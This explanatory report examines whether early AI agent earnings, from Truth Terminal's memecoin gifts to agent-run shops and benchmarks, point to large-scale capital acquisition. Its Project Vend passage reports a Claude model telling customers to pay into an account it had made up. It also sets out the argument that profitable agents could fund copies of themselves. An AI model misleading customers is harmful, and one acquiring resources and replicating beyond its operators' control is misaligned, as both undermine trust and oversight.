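# Whether early AI agent earnings extrapolate to large-scale capital acquisition

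## The episodes of 2023 to 2026 and the two ways of reading them

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Between 2023 and 2026, people began to give agents cash to start shops, let them trade, and pay them for work. In a few cases, people sent agents money simply because they found them funny. Most of these agents earned little or lost what they had, but a few received far more. The best known is Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X. Its holdings of a joke cryptocurrency passed $1 million in October 2024.

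Some observers took these episodes as an early sign that AI systems will be able to acquire capital on a large scale. Others saw small, fragile sums that depended on people at every step. Which reading is right depends on what brought the money in, and that is hard to understand without knowing how an agent comes to have money.

### Agents, operators and wallets

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for days. An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up, pays for it and can stop it.

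Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* illustrates how much the operator supplies. The lab gave an OpenAI model a Mac mini with administrator rights, a new email address, a checking account with $250, a virtual Visa card with another $100, and a working iPhone app to build a business on. The instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours, the agent had brought in no new revenue.

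That agent had a bank account because its operator had arranged one. An agent without an operator would struggle to open an account, since banks must establish who their customers are and an AI model has no legal identity. A crypto wallet, by contrast, is a pair of cryptographic keys, which PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes as existing independently of human identity. One key yields an address to which anyone can send coins. The other signs transfers out, and any person or program that has it can spend the money.

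In March 2026, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said of AI agents, "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet" (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *When AI agents start making payments*). Armstrong had a commercial interest in saying so, since Coinbase had built wallet infrastructure for agents the month before (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Still, agents can't pass a bank's identity checks, which explains much of why so many early episodes ran on crypto. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that could pay for their own existence, adds two further attractions. Nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level, and some sellers of computing power accept crypto, so an agent could in principle pay its running costs straight from its wallet.

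An agent can have a wallet in its name without having custody, which means control of the keys, passwords or signatures needed to move the money. Truth Terminal had a wallet address, but it could move funds only through its creator, the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey.

Much of the early money took the form of memecoins, cryptocurrencies with no use beyond speculation, usually built on a joke or a public figure. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, calls them a way of monetising the spread of an idea: a coin can go from nothing to a valuation in the billions because everyone happens to be looking at it. This makes the figures treacherous. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, put Truth Terminal's holding at about 1.93 million tokens of a coin named GOAT, and at 52 cents a token that came to just over $1 million. Such a figure is a paper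 value: holdings multiplied by the last traded price. The realisable value is the cash that selling the holdings would bring in, and it can be far less, because each sale uses up a willing buyer and pushes the price down for the next. (Lazar thought that by late October 2024 enough people were trading GOAT for the agent to turn a good part of its holding into cash.)

The total value of all GOAT tokens, a much larger figure, also circulated. It had reached almost $900 million by the time Lazar wrote on October 25, 2024. This total was easy to confuse with the value of Truth Terminal's own holdings, which were about 0.2% of the tokens. The Daily Dot traced the story's spread to a post by an X account named AISafetyMemes, and took the post to mean that the AI was worth $150 million.

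### Five kinds of money

Gifts are the simplest kind of earnings, since somebody sends money and the agent owes nothing in return. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin, which Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discuss in *Truth Terminal*, on their own firm's podcast. It is not quite clear who received the money, since the journalist Burt Helm understood it as an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project. The GOAT tokens were also gifts. Other people created the coin and sent the bot some, and the price went up. Both gifts were attention windfalls, money that arrives because people find an agent novel or entertaining rather than because it sold them something useful.

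The most recent large test of whether AI agents can earn revenue by selling products to customers is *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), from December 2026. It was run by Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run shops, cafés and vending machines and studies how they do. Three leading models each started five real businesses, and all fifteen lost money. Each business started with $1,000, and together they made twelve sales for $825.91 in revenue (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

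Pay for tasks is a fee for a piece of work, like a freelancer's. Figures are scarce. Qu and colleagues cite a developer, Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 from them in a week, or about ten cents a post. This is piecework only in a loose sense, because the money came from platform payouts rather than a client.

Qu and colleagues cite several research projects on agents that trade stocks and cryptocurrency, but do not report that any of them made a profit.

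Entrusted capital, finally, is money that people give an agent to manage while keeping their claim on it. According to the broadcaster Kim Komando's episode *World's first AI store manager*, Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, received $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, haggle with suppliers and hire staff. The money was the operator's own, which is a weaker sign of trust than money from outside investors would have been.

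| Kind of money | Representative episode | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Marc Andreessen sends bitcoin to Truth Terminal | $50,000 | Horowitz and Andreessen |
| Sales revenue | Three models run fifteen businesses for 77 hours | $825.91 in sales; $2,742 lost overall, before compute | Faisal |
| Pay for tasks | An agent publishes over 2,000 blog posts | About $200 in a week | Qu and colleagues |
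| Trading profit | Research agents trade stocks and cryptocurrency | No profit reported | Qu and colleagues |
| Entrusted capital | Luna receives money to open a shop | $100,000 | *World's first AI store manager* |

These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be added up. The $100,000 is the largest sum in the table but the weakest evidence of earning, since Luna had earned none of it. Revenue also isn't profit, and the gap can be wide for agents because the model costs money to run. The result that matters is therefore profit net of compute, meaning after paying for model usage. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each spent around $360 on real-world transactions and around $2,800 on model usage over 72 hours. They had no revenue, so together they lost nearly $3,200.

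### What counts as large

This report distinguishes three scales of capital. Thousands of dollars pay for an experiment, such as a website, some advertising and a few days of model usage, and an operator can lose that much without much regret. Nearly all the episodes in which an agent sold something were at this scale. Millions are enough to run a small company, with employees or many agents running for a long time. Truth Terminal reached this scale on paper, mostly through gifts. Large-scale capital acquisition here means billions, the size of a large corporation or a major investment fund. No agent in these episodes has held anything close to that.

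If the fifteen MMM-Bench businesses had kept up their pace of sales for a year, their combined revenue would have been about $94,000 before costs. A billion dollars a year is more than ten thousand times that. Truth Terminal's first million would have to grow a thousandfold to reach a billion.

### The windfall reading

On the windfall reading, the early episodes show that capital flows readily to AI, so larger sums should follow.

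Truth Terminal is the best evidence for the view that early earnings will grow, because the bot was not very capable. It ran on a version of Llama 70b, a freely available model, and Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that it "reasons like a toddler". Yet it became a millionaire on paper. If such a weak system could attract that much money without a product, a business plan or a bank account, an agent with all three ought to do better. Lazar reports that Ayrey called the episode "a shot across the bow" from a future in which agents and bots take part in the human economy. Ayrey also told Agnew that people do not realise how much unused ability current models already have. In both remarks he treats the episode as a beginning, but he does not predict how much agents will earn.

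Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs Andon Labs, makes the case from ordinary business. The company's first vending machine, at the offices of the AI developer Anthropic, led within a year to shops and a café where agents make the decisions. In June 2026 Petersson said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He guessed that AI was zero years away from running a vending business, perhaps two from running something like Walmart and perhaps five from health care. He conceded that agents do better in simpler operations and that an agent with a hundred requests at once "gets a bit overwhelmed". But he expects AI to be smarter than humans within two or three years, in which case such faults would be temporary.

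Newer material also supports this side. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported in November that monthly revenue had grown by 127.7% at one business run by the agent Steve-001, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. Revenue can grow without producing a profit, and a large percentage increase can start from a small base.

What turns all this into an argument about large sums is that software can be copied. Qu and colleagues write down the condition under which an agent pays its own way:

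E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and the right side is its costs over the same period: running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that earns less than its costs depends on a subsidy from its operator. Once it earns more, it can save up, rent another machine and start a copy of itself, which can do the same. A business that clears $10 a day is trivial, but ten thousand of them clear $100,000 a day, provided that customers exist for all of them. Costs are also falling. Qu and colleagues cite one model whose maker put its running cost at about a dollar an hour. On this view, we would expect a string of small losses shortly before agents break even, so little can be inferred from those losses.

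### The ceiling reading

On the ceiling reading, the same episodes show real limits, because the sums were small, fragile and dependent on humans.

On this reading, most of the money would not have come in without people, and its supporters can begin by pointing to who did the work. An unknown person created GOAT. Ayrey chose which posts Truth Terminal would answer, and told Agnew how he picks among the branches of text the model produces. Even Lazar, who took the episode seriously, wrote that it was "definitely not about AIs acting wholly autonomously". Luna's two full-time employees have contracts with Andon Labs.

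Across the five kinds, the big sums were gifts, and gifts to the first AI millionaire may owe a lot to its being the first. Agents that had to sell something to strangers took in hundreds of dollars or nothing. Outdated models cannot explain those low takings, because MMM-Bench used Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which were among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Running a real shop did not settle the matter in Petersson's favour either. Three months after his remarks, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the news site SFGate that Luna's shop was losing money fast.

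Qu and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this side. They find little proof that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. They note that most agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of income, typically a memecoin, which a change in a platform's rules could cut off. They also cite the first release of the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from real freelance projects, on which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That figure predates the models of 2026, so it is now somewhat weaker evidence. A more durable claim is that self-supporting agents face "barriers that are not resolved by scaling alone", including errors that accumulate over long tasks.

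Yet the central claim of Qu and colleagues is that self-supporting agents are a near-term possibility, so they do not hold the ceiling reading themselves. They argue that an agent could support itself with a narrow line of work or an occasional good month, so economic difficulty may delay such agents without ruling them out. The people who ran the failed businesses are similarly guarded. Asked whether an agent could produce real business results, Bottleneck Labs answered "Not yet". According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded from MMM-Bench that models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

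Hardly anyone claims that agents were reliably profitable by the end of 2026. The two readings differ on why they were not. If agents lose money because they forget orders and waste their advertising budget, better models should fix that. But more capable agents may still lose money if the cause is that attention is scarce, buyers are wary or the law recognises only human owners.

### The bottlenecks

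A bottleneck is the factor that currently limits how much an agent can earn or keep. Removing one tends to expose another, so an agent that learns to sell may still be unable to keep the proceeds.

The first bottleneck is attention, because the largest early sums depended on it. It is unclear whether an agent can attract attention deliberately, and whether attention will still bring in money once AI agents are no longer a novelty. Finding customers is a separate problem, since many people will look at a curiosity without buying from it. The usual measure is the conversion rate, the share of visitors or clicks that become purchases. Reliability is whether an agent can keep doing for weeks what it did on the first day. The agent's money also raises questions of custody, meaning who can move it and who legally owns it, and of theft, since people may try to trick the agent or break into its accounts.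 The last bottleneck is scale. A method that earns a thousand dollars may stop working at a million because the market is too small, rivals copy it, or banks and regulators begin to scrutinize it.

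## What a small sum can and cannot predict about a large one

An agent that earns $200 in a week may go on to earn much more, or it may have found the only $200 available. To tell which, we need to know what kept it from earning more that week.

### The parts of an income

Over any period, an agent's net income is roughly

net income = reach × conversion rate × margin × share kept − costs

Reach is the number of people or programs that see the offer, and the conversion rate is the share of them that buy. Margin is what the agent makes on each sale after paying for the goods. The share kept is the fraction of that money left after theft and error. Costs are what the agent pays whether or not it sells anything, such as model usage and rent. Qu and colleagues itemise costs in their break-even condition but treat revenue as a single term, which this formula splits into parts. The formula suits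 sales best, but it also works for gifts if "buying" means sending money.

*x402 Week in Production* reports Cruz's sales of data through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online resource when requesting it. The offers drew 689 automated requests, five payments and $0.11 in revenue, which is a conversion rate of about 0.7% and 2.2 cents per sale. Revenue is the product of requests, conversion rate and price, so a very low value for one limits the total even if the others improve. At 2.2 cents per sale, revenue would have been only about $15 even if every request had ended in a purchase.

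Costs work differently because they are subtracted at the end. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) gives the example of a trading system that makes money in simulations on past prices but loses money once the cost of running the model is included. Cheaper models would fix that, but even a free model wouldn't fix low sales. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days the agent's model usage costs at least as much as the café takes in, and that on most days the café logs fewer than ten purchases.

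The formula also shows how the main bottleneck can shift from conversion to reach. Suppose an agent's shop gets 10,000 visitors a month, 0.1% of them buy, each sale brings in $20, the agent keeps 90% of the money and its monthly costs are $500. The shop makes ten sales, and the agent keeps $180 and loses $320. If a better model raises the conversion rate to 2%, the monthly profit is $3,100. Another twentyfold increase in sales would have to come mostly from reach, since conversion alone would require 40% of visitors to buy. The new visitors will probably be less interested than the earlier ones, so the conversion rate will fall as the audience grows.

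Economists study this pattern as a weak-link or O-ring problem. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the second name to the defective gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model work in which the qualities of many tasks multiply, and conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more than how exposed the average task is to automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to whole economies. Each of us has 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because people must still decide what to compute. Jones expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. These models describe jobs and growth rather than an agent's shop, but the qualities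 of the shop's tasks multiply in the same way.

Multiplication can also support the windfall reading. An agent that is a tenth as good as a competent shopkeeper at attracting visitors, at persuading them and at pricing will earn a thousandth of the shopkeeper's revenue, so its income makes it look further from competence than it is. If a new model doubles all three factors, revenue rises eightfold. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) finds a similar pattern in production that follows a sequence of steps, where the returns to better AI can dip before they rise. A flat stretch in agents' earnings is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

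### From $10,000 to $1 billion

A billion dollars is 100,000 times $10,000. That is five orders of magnitude, or about 16.6 doublings. At a monthly growth rate g, the number of months it takes is

ln(100,000) / ln(1 + g)

At 10% a month, this comes to about 121 months, or ten years. At 5% it is nearly twenty years, and at 20% a little over five.

The ten-year figure assumes that the agent earns in proportion to what it already has, at the same rate, 121 times in a row. This is the most doubtful assumption in the extrapolation, and one very small agent shows why. Its operator, a developer in Poland, described it in an application on the funding site Manifund. In August 2026 the developer gave the agent a wallet with 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and told it to pay for itself. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, an increase of 5.2%. At that monthly rate, it would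 pass $1 billion in about 29 years.

However, the $1.11 came from bounties, which are rewards for completing a posted task, and having more money does not help the agent win more of them. If the agent added $1.11 every month, it would need about 75 million years. Both calculations also leave out the server, which cost around $10 a day. With that cost included, the agent lost about fourteen times its starting money in a month.

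The income formula has no term for capital. Money in the bank raises income only if spending it improves one of the factors, for example by buying advertisements that widen reach. Trading is the exception, because its return is a percentage of the money at stake. Even when more money does raise income, the rate of return is unlikely to last. An agent will tend to use up its best opportunities first, Qu and colleagues expect profit opportunities to decay as platforms change their rules, and some limits appear only with large sums. An agent that grows its money by 10% a month would also need about two years to recover from losing 90% of it to a single theft or bad trade.

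There is some direct evidence that early returns do not last. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested AI trading systems that had looked successful. One of them, FinMem, had reportedly gained about 62% on Tesla shares over six months. Rerun over the same six months with GPT-4o, it gained about 5%. Across two decades and more than 100 stocks, the advantages reported in earlier studies shrank markedly. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would trade. But the earlier studies used short periods and a handful of stocks, some already known to be winners, which would be a flaw in a test of any model.

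### Which cases get noticed

The same problem affects the episodes of 2023 to 2026, because they are not a random sample. The business researcher Jerker Denrell calls one form of it the "undersampling of failure". As Krakovsky (2004) explains, firms with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, and information about what they tried becomes scarce. Risky strategies produce both the best and the worst results, so anyone who looks only at the survivors will conclude that risk improves results. Truth Terminal is the extreme case among agents. People heard of it because it became rich on paper, and nobody has counted the bots that posted jokes with a wallet address and received nothing.

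Public payment records reveal some failures that hardly anyone would otherwise know about. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, matched sellers in the main x402 catalogue against payments on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses. Of the 811 distinct payment addresses that sellers had listed, 187 had never received any payments. Among the other 624, median lifetime revenue was $3.96, and only 97 had earned $100 or more. These sellers offer services to agents but need not be agents themselves.

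Correcting for missing failures favours the ceiling reading. But some successes are probably missing too, because an operator whose agent had found a profitable trade would have good reason to keep it secret, and an agent's blunders make a better story than a small, steady profit.

Even a complete record would leave the problem of heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large cases make up most of the total, and most cases are far from the average. If 999 agents earn $4 each and one earns $1 million, the mean is about $1,004 and the median is $4. Ling and colleagues found this kind of concentration on x402, with Gini coefficients above 0.98 for payers, recipients and the value paid. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one party has everything.

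About 85% of x402 payments on Base stayed within a single wallet or a linked cluster of wallets, and the highest-earning sellers were the hubs of such clusters. Ling and colleagues could only estimate independent trade at between $188,000 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million in payments.

So the largest case is a poor guide to the typical one, which weakens the windfall reading if we want to know what the next agent will earn. It matters less if we want to know whether any agent will get rich. If one agent in a thousand made a fortune, a group of fifteen would contain no winner 98.5% of the time, so the fifteen losses in MMM-Bench are about what we would expect if fortunes were rare. At 95% confidence, fifteen failures in fifteen independent trials cannot rule out a success rate as high as 18%, and these trials were not really independent, since three models ran all the businesses on one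 platform. A rare winner would still not be a model to copy, because extreme performance can indicate unreliability, as *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) argues.

Experiments are also biased, but mostly in the other direction, because researchers who want to find out where agents break often choose conditions that a business would avoid. Luna's shop in San Francisco has no price tags because its founders wanted customers to have to pick up a phone and ask the agent, according to Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Faisal reports that MMM-Bench prohibited unsolicited messages to possible customers and required each business to offer something that people could not get by asking a chatbot. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the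 company's office in 2025, the customers were employees who immediately tried to make it misbehave. An operator who only wanted to make money could drop such conditions, so these results probably understate what agents can earn, which favours the windfall reading.

Experiments can also make agents look better at earning money than they are. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Publicity also brings in people who would never visit an ordinary shop. According to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), the only customers a New York Times reporter described at Luna's shop were two tourists from Sydney who had used AI to plan their holiday.

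How these results look also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one. Truth Terminal's result was astonishing for a chatbot but less so for the mascot of a memecoin, since other memecoins have risen just as abruptly. Human founders with $1,000, 77 hours and the same rules would be a fairer comparison for the MMM-Bench businesses than established shops, which make them look hopeless. Many of those founders would probably have lost money too.

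### Limits of models and limits of their surroundings

Evidence about what a model does badly can go out of date with the next release. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Lichtenberg reports that about a year later, Petersson doubted that people could run the vending machine much better. Better scaffolding, meaning the prompts and tools around a model, may also explain some of that improvement. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to scaffolding, which an operator can improve at any time.

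Evidence about an agent's surroundings stays relevant longer. The developer in Poland went through the whole x402 registry on August 21, 2026, and found 15,155 listings with about $32,000 in total sales over 30 days. One gift card seller accounted for 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. A more capable model that joined the registry the next day would have found the same few buyers. If agents become common, they may become customers too, but the release of a new model isn't enough to make that happen.

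| Factor | What a better model could improve | What it could not change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Posts and advertisements | How much attention people have to give |
| Conversion rate | The offer and the answers to questions | Whether anyone needs the product |
| Margin | Pricing and haggling | Rivals using the same model |
| Share kept | Resistance to tricks, fewer errors | Who legally owns the money |
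| Costs | Fewer failed attempts | Rent and fees |

A new model usually reaches many operators at about the same time, so an ability that would make one agent rich may only lower prices once its rivals have it too.

It can be hard to tell which kind of limit applies. The Polish developer's agent had made 50 bounty submissions without a rejection and had won two first places, yet it had never sold anything. The developer admits that one agent run by one person cannot show whether agents are unable to cover their own costs or this one just isn't good enough. One way to find out would be to give a competent person the same wallet, tools and rules. If the person did well, the problem would be the model. If the person also failed, the likelier cause would be the market or the set-up.

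### What each reading has to assume

The windfall reading extends to billions only if better models can raise the factors that are now near zero and capital keeps producing more capital at a rate that does not fall much. The argument from copying also assumes that reach grows with the number of copies.

The ceiling reading holds only if the important limits lie in the agents' surroundings or in faults that persist from one model to the next. Experimental results must also carry over to agents whose operators choose the most promising market and shut down whatever fails. Defenders of this reading can accept Qu and colleagues' point that narrow or occasional profits may keep an agent running, because covering a server bill is very far from acquiring a billion dollars.

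*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a similar disagreement about economic growth. Economists tend to forecast modest effects from AI, largely because they treat weak links as serious constraints, while AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years. With agents, an operator could test part of the disagreement cheaply by putting a new model in charge of an existing business, keeping everything else the same, and seeing which of the factors change.

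## How an online persona turned attention into millions

Truth Terminal sold nothing, and its rise was an extreme outlier. Still, the causes of that rise are easier to trace than those of most fortunes, because the bot posted in public and anyone can look up transfers on a blockchain.

### From two chatbots to a coin

In March 2024 Ayrey started a side project called the Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, talked to each other about the nature of existence. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, the conversations went on for months and often turned to "goatse", an obscene joke image from the 1990s web. In April Ayrey published a paper, co-written with Claude, about the mock religion that came out of the conversations.

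He then fine-tuned the Llama model, training it further on a smaller body of text so that it would pick up the style and subject matter. The text included his own conversations with Claude, and he told Agnew it came to maybe 500 megabytes. On June 17 he gave the resulting bot an account on X. Helm reported in The Information that it had only a few dozen followers at first.

That changed when Andreessen noticed it. On July 8 and 9 he joked with the bot in public and sent it the $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* adds that the bot pitched him its own token, which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Users began replying to the bot, hoping to qualify, then lost interest when no token appeared. According to Lazar, Ayrey also signalled in August that he might do something similar.

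On October 10, an anonymous user launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin on the Solana blockchain. The bot, whose posts Ayrey approved, endorsed the coin. Two days later, the bot replied to a request for a wallet address, and people sent it about 1.93 million GOAT.

CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* lists a launch-day low of $0.0000195 for GOAT, which made all one billion tokens worth $19,500. By October 15, the bot's share alone was worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). A fund manager told the crypto news site Unchained that the number of GOAT holders grew from 4,000 to 40,000 within two weeks of the launch. The price peaked on November 17 at $1.36, some 70,000 times the launch-day low, which made all the tokens worth $1.36 billion.

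By early September 2025 GOAT had fallen to about $79 million, according to MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (GOAT)*. In August 2026 Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* listed it at less than $14 million, 99% below the peak, with less than $120,000 traded in a day.

| Date | All GOAT tokens | The 1.93 million tokens sent to the bot | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
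| October 15, 2024 | About $330 million | $635,000 | Arkham |
| October 24, 2024 | $711 million | $1.4 million | Unchained |
| November 17, 2024 | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| September 4, 2025 | $79 million | $152,000 | MarketBeat |
| August 12, 2026 | $13.8 million | $27,000 | Delta |

The third column shows what the original gift would have been worth if nobody had touched it. It peaked at $2.6 million, so GOAT cannot account for the tens of millions that were later attributed to the bot. Most of that came from other coins, which people sent to the bot because of what had happened to GOAT.

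### Why strangers send free coins

Creating a memecoin costs almost nothing, so there are far more of them than anyone could follow, and the hard part for a creator is getting anybody to look. *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (Kamat, 2026) reports that only 0.198% of the coins, or about 1,650, "graduated" within 24 hours. A coin graduates when buyers have put in enough money for it to move from pump.fun's starting system to the open market.

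A gift to a famous wallet is a cheap way to do that. Anyone can see what the wallet contains, and traders following Truth Terminal checked it often, so a coin sent there was seen by the people who buy such coins. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Within two weeks of GOAT's launch, the wallet held over 300 tokens, most with no real value. By January 2025 it held more than 500, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*.

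The gift is closer to an advertising expense than to a donation, because the sender gives up very little. Suppose somebody creates a billion tokens, buys a tenth of them for a few hundred dollars while the price is near zero, and sends a fifth of those to the bot. If nothing happens, the sender has lost less than a hundred dollars on the gift. If the bot mentions the coin, the sender still has 80 million tokens, which may now be worth a great deal.

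The gift would also give a human celebrity a reason to promote the coin. A language model probably doesn't respond to a balance it cannot spend, but the people around it can respond to gifts of their own. Ayrey had reported holding 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth over $800,000 in late October 2024, and those tokens were also gifts, according to Blockworks.

### What an endorsement does to the price

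Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* states that "memecoins turn attention into money." This conversion depends on how the coins get their prices.

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes the price of a new coin on pump.fun as following a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase, so later buyers get fewer tokens for the same money. Each trade also returns the coin to the site's front page, so buying itself attracts more attention.

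Coins that have left pump.fun often trade in a pool, a stock of cash and tokens that anyone can swap one for the other. (The "cash" is usually another cryptocurrency, but dollars make the arithmetic easier.) A common kind is the constant-product pool, in which trades must keep the following product the same, leaving fees aside:

cash × tokens = constant

The price at any moment is the cash in the pool divided by the number of tokens in it. In a pool with $2 million in cash and 2 million tokens, each token costs $1. If a few people read the bot's post and together spend $200,000 on tokens, the cash rises to $2.2 million, the number of tokens in the pool must fall to about 1.82 million, and the price rises to $1.21.

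Now suppose that 100 million tokens exist, nearly all of them in people's wallets. Holders value their tokens at the latest price, so $200,000 of buying has added $21 million to the coin's total market value. A wallet with 5 million gifted tokens has gained $1.05 million on paper, though nobody has sent it anything since the gift.

There is decent evidence that the bot's posts could set this off. In late October 2024, after Armstrong of Coinbase offered the bot its own wallet, it replied by asking him what species Russell was. Unchained reports that traders guessed Russell was Armstrong's dog, and that a dog-themed coin called RUSSELL jumped in price shortly afterwards. The bot had no obvious reason to bring up the coin, and nothing else obviously explains the jump. Endorsements by people appear to work in a similar way. *PoliFi Tokens and the Trump Effect* (2025) cites research showing that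 celebrity endorsements helped projects meet higher fundraising goals in an earlier kind of token sale.

It is harder to say how much of GOAT's rise the bot caused. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* credits the endorsements with "some measure" of it, which seems about right. Swarms of automated accounts on X were looking for popular jokes and promoting coins based on them. The story also featured a famous investor, Andreessen, although he denied any connection to GOAT. An AI persona was not enough by itself. Lazar mentions another AI account, Fi, which had a coin launched in its honour shortly before, but that coin failed.

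As GOAT rose, the bot's wallet became news. Headlines about the "first AI millionaire" brought more people to the bot, which gave more creators a reason to send it coins. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) calls the episode an illustration of hyperstition, the idea that a fiction can become real by getting people to act on it. The most lucrative gift was a coin called Fartcoin. According to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*, the bot's Fartcoin holdings rose in value from $40,000 to $25 million.

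### What the wallet was worth

On October 24, 2024, the wallet held about $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens. Estimates of its later peak range from about $40 million to $66 million. Vasileva puts the total at $43 million in January 2025, but more than $25 million of that was in a single token, BORI.

Such a wide spread is unsurprising, since prices could move by a fifth in a day and Ayrey was moving assets to new addresses at the time. Many memecoins also have no usable price. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of market manipulation, could get economic data in dollars for only 65% of the 31,811 coins it collected, and it notes that a price cannot be determined for a coin without a trading pool. The total value of 500 such tokens therefore depends on which ones are counted.

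All these totals, even the lowest, are paper values. One token in the wallet, SCOOP, shows how little a paper value can mean. Fans searching the Infinite Backrooms logs found a passage that described the coin and included a request for half the supply. They created the coin and sent Truth Terminal that share. The gift was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. But a holder with half of all the tokens can't sell them at the market price, because that price comes from trades in a small fraction of the other half.

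The pool from the earlier example makes it possible to put a number on this. It has $2 million in cash and 2 million tokens at $1 each, so the constant is 4 trillion. The wallet sells its 5 million tokens, marked at $5 million. The pool now contains 7 million tokens, and the cash left in it must be

4 trillion / 7 million ≈ $571,000

The seller receives the rest of the $2 million, about $1.43 million, which is 29 cents for each token marked at a dollar. The sale also drives the price down to about 8 cents, so everyone else's tokens lose 92% of their paper value.

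More generally, if a pool holds C dollars in cash and tokens worth the same amount, selling tokens marked at V brings in

C × V / (C + V)

The proceeds can never exceed C, however large V becomes. Tokens marked at $50 million would bring in only about $1.92 million from the same pool. Selling in small portions does not increase the total unless new buyers arrive between sales.

A real sale may bring in more or less than the single-pool formula suggests. Buyers may step in when a coin looks cheap, and a popular coin trades on several exchanges at once, but other holders may panic when they see the famous wallet selling. GOAT was probably among the easier coins to sell, since $1.4 million is a small amount for a coin worth over $700 million. In 2026, when GOAT was worth about $19 million, CoinMarketCap listed its liquidity at 7.64% of that, or roughly $1.4 million.

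The same gap exists outside AI. Donald Trump holds 15.75 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called WLFI, with a paper value of more than $920 million, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry. White thinks a realistic figure is considerably lower, because there are limits on when and how he can sell and a large sale would crash the price. His financial disclosure gives "over $50 million", though it is not clear where that number comes from.

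### What was actually sold

The best-documented sale took place on January 21, 2025. Ayrey and a finance committee that managed the bot's assets had been discussing how to cash out without crashing the coins' prices. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer to purchase 15 million Fartcoin privately, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. About 5.1 million Fartcoin, worth $7.4 million, remained unsold, so the sale covered roughly three quarters of the holding.

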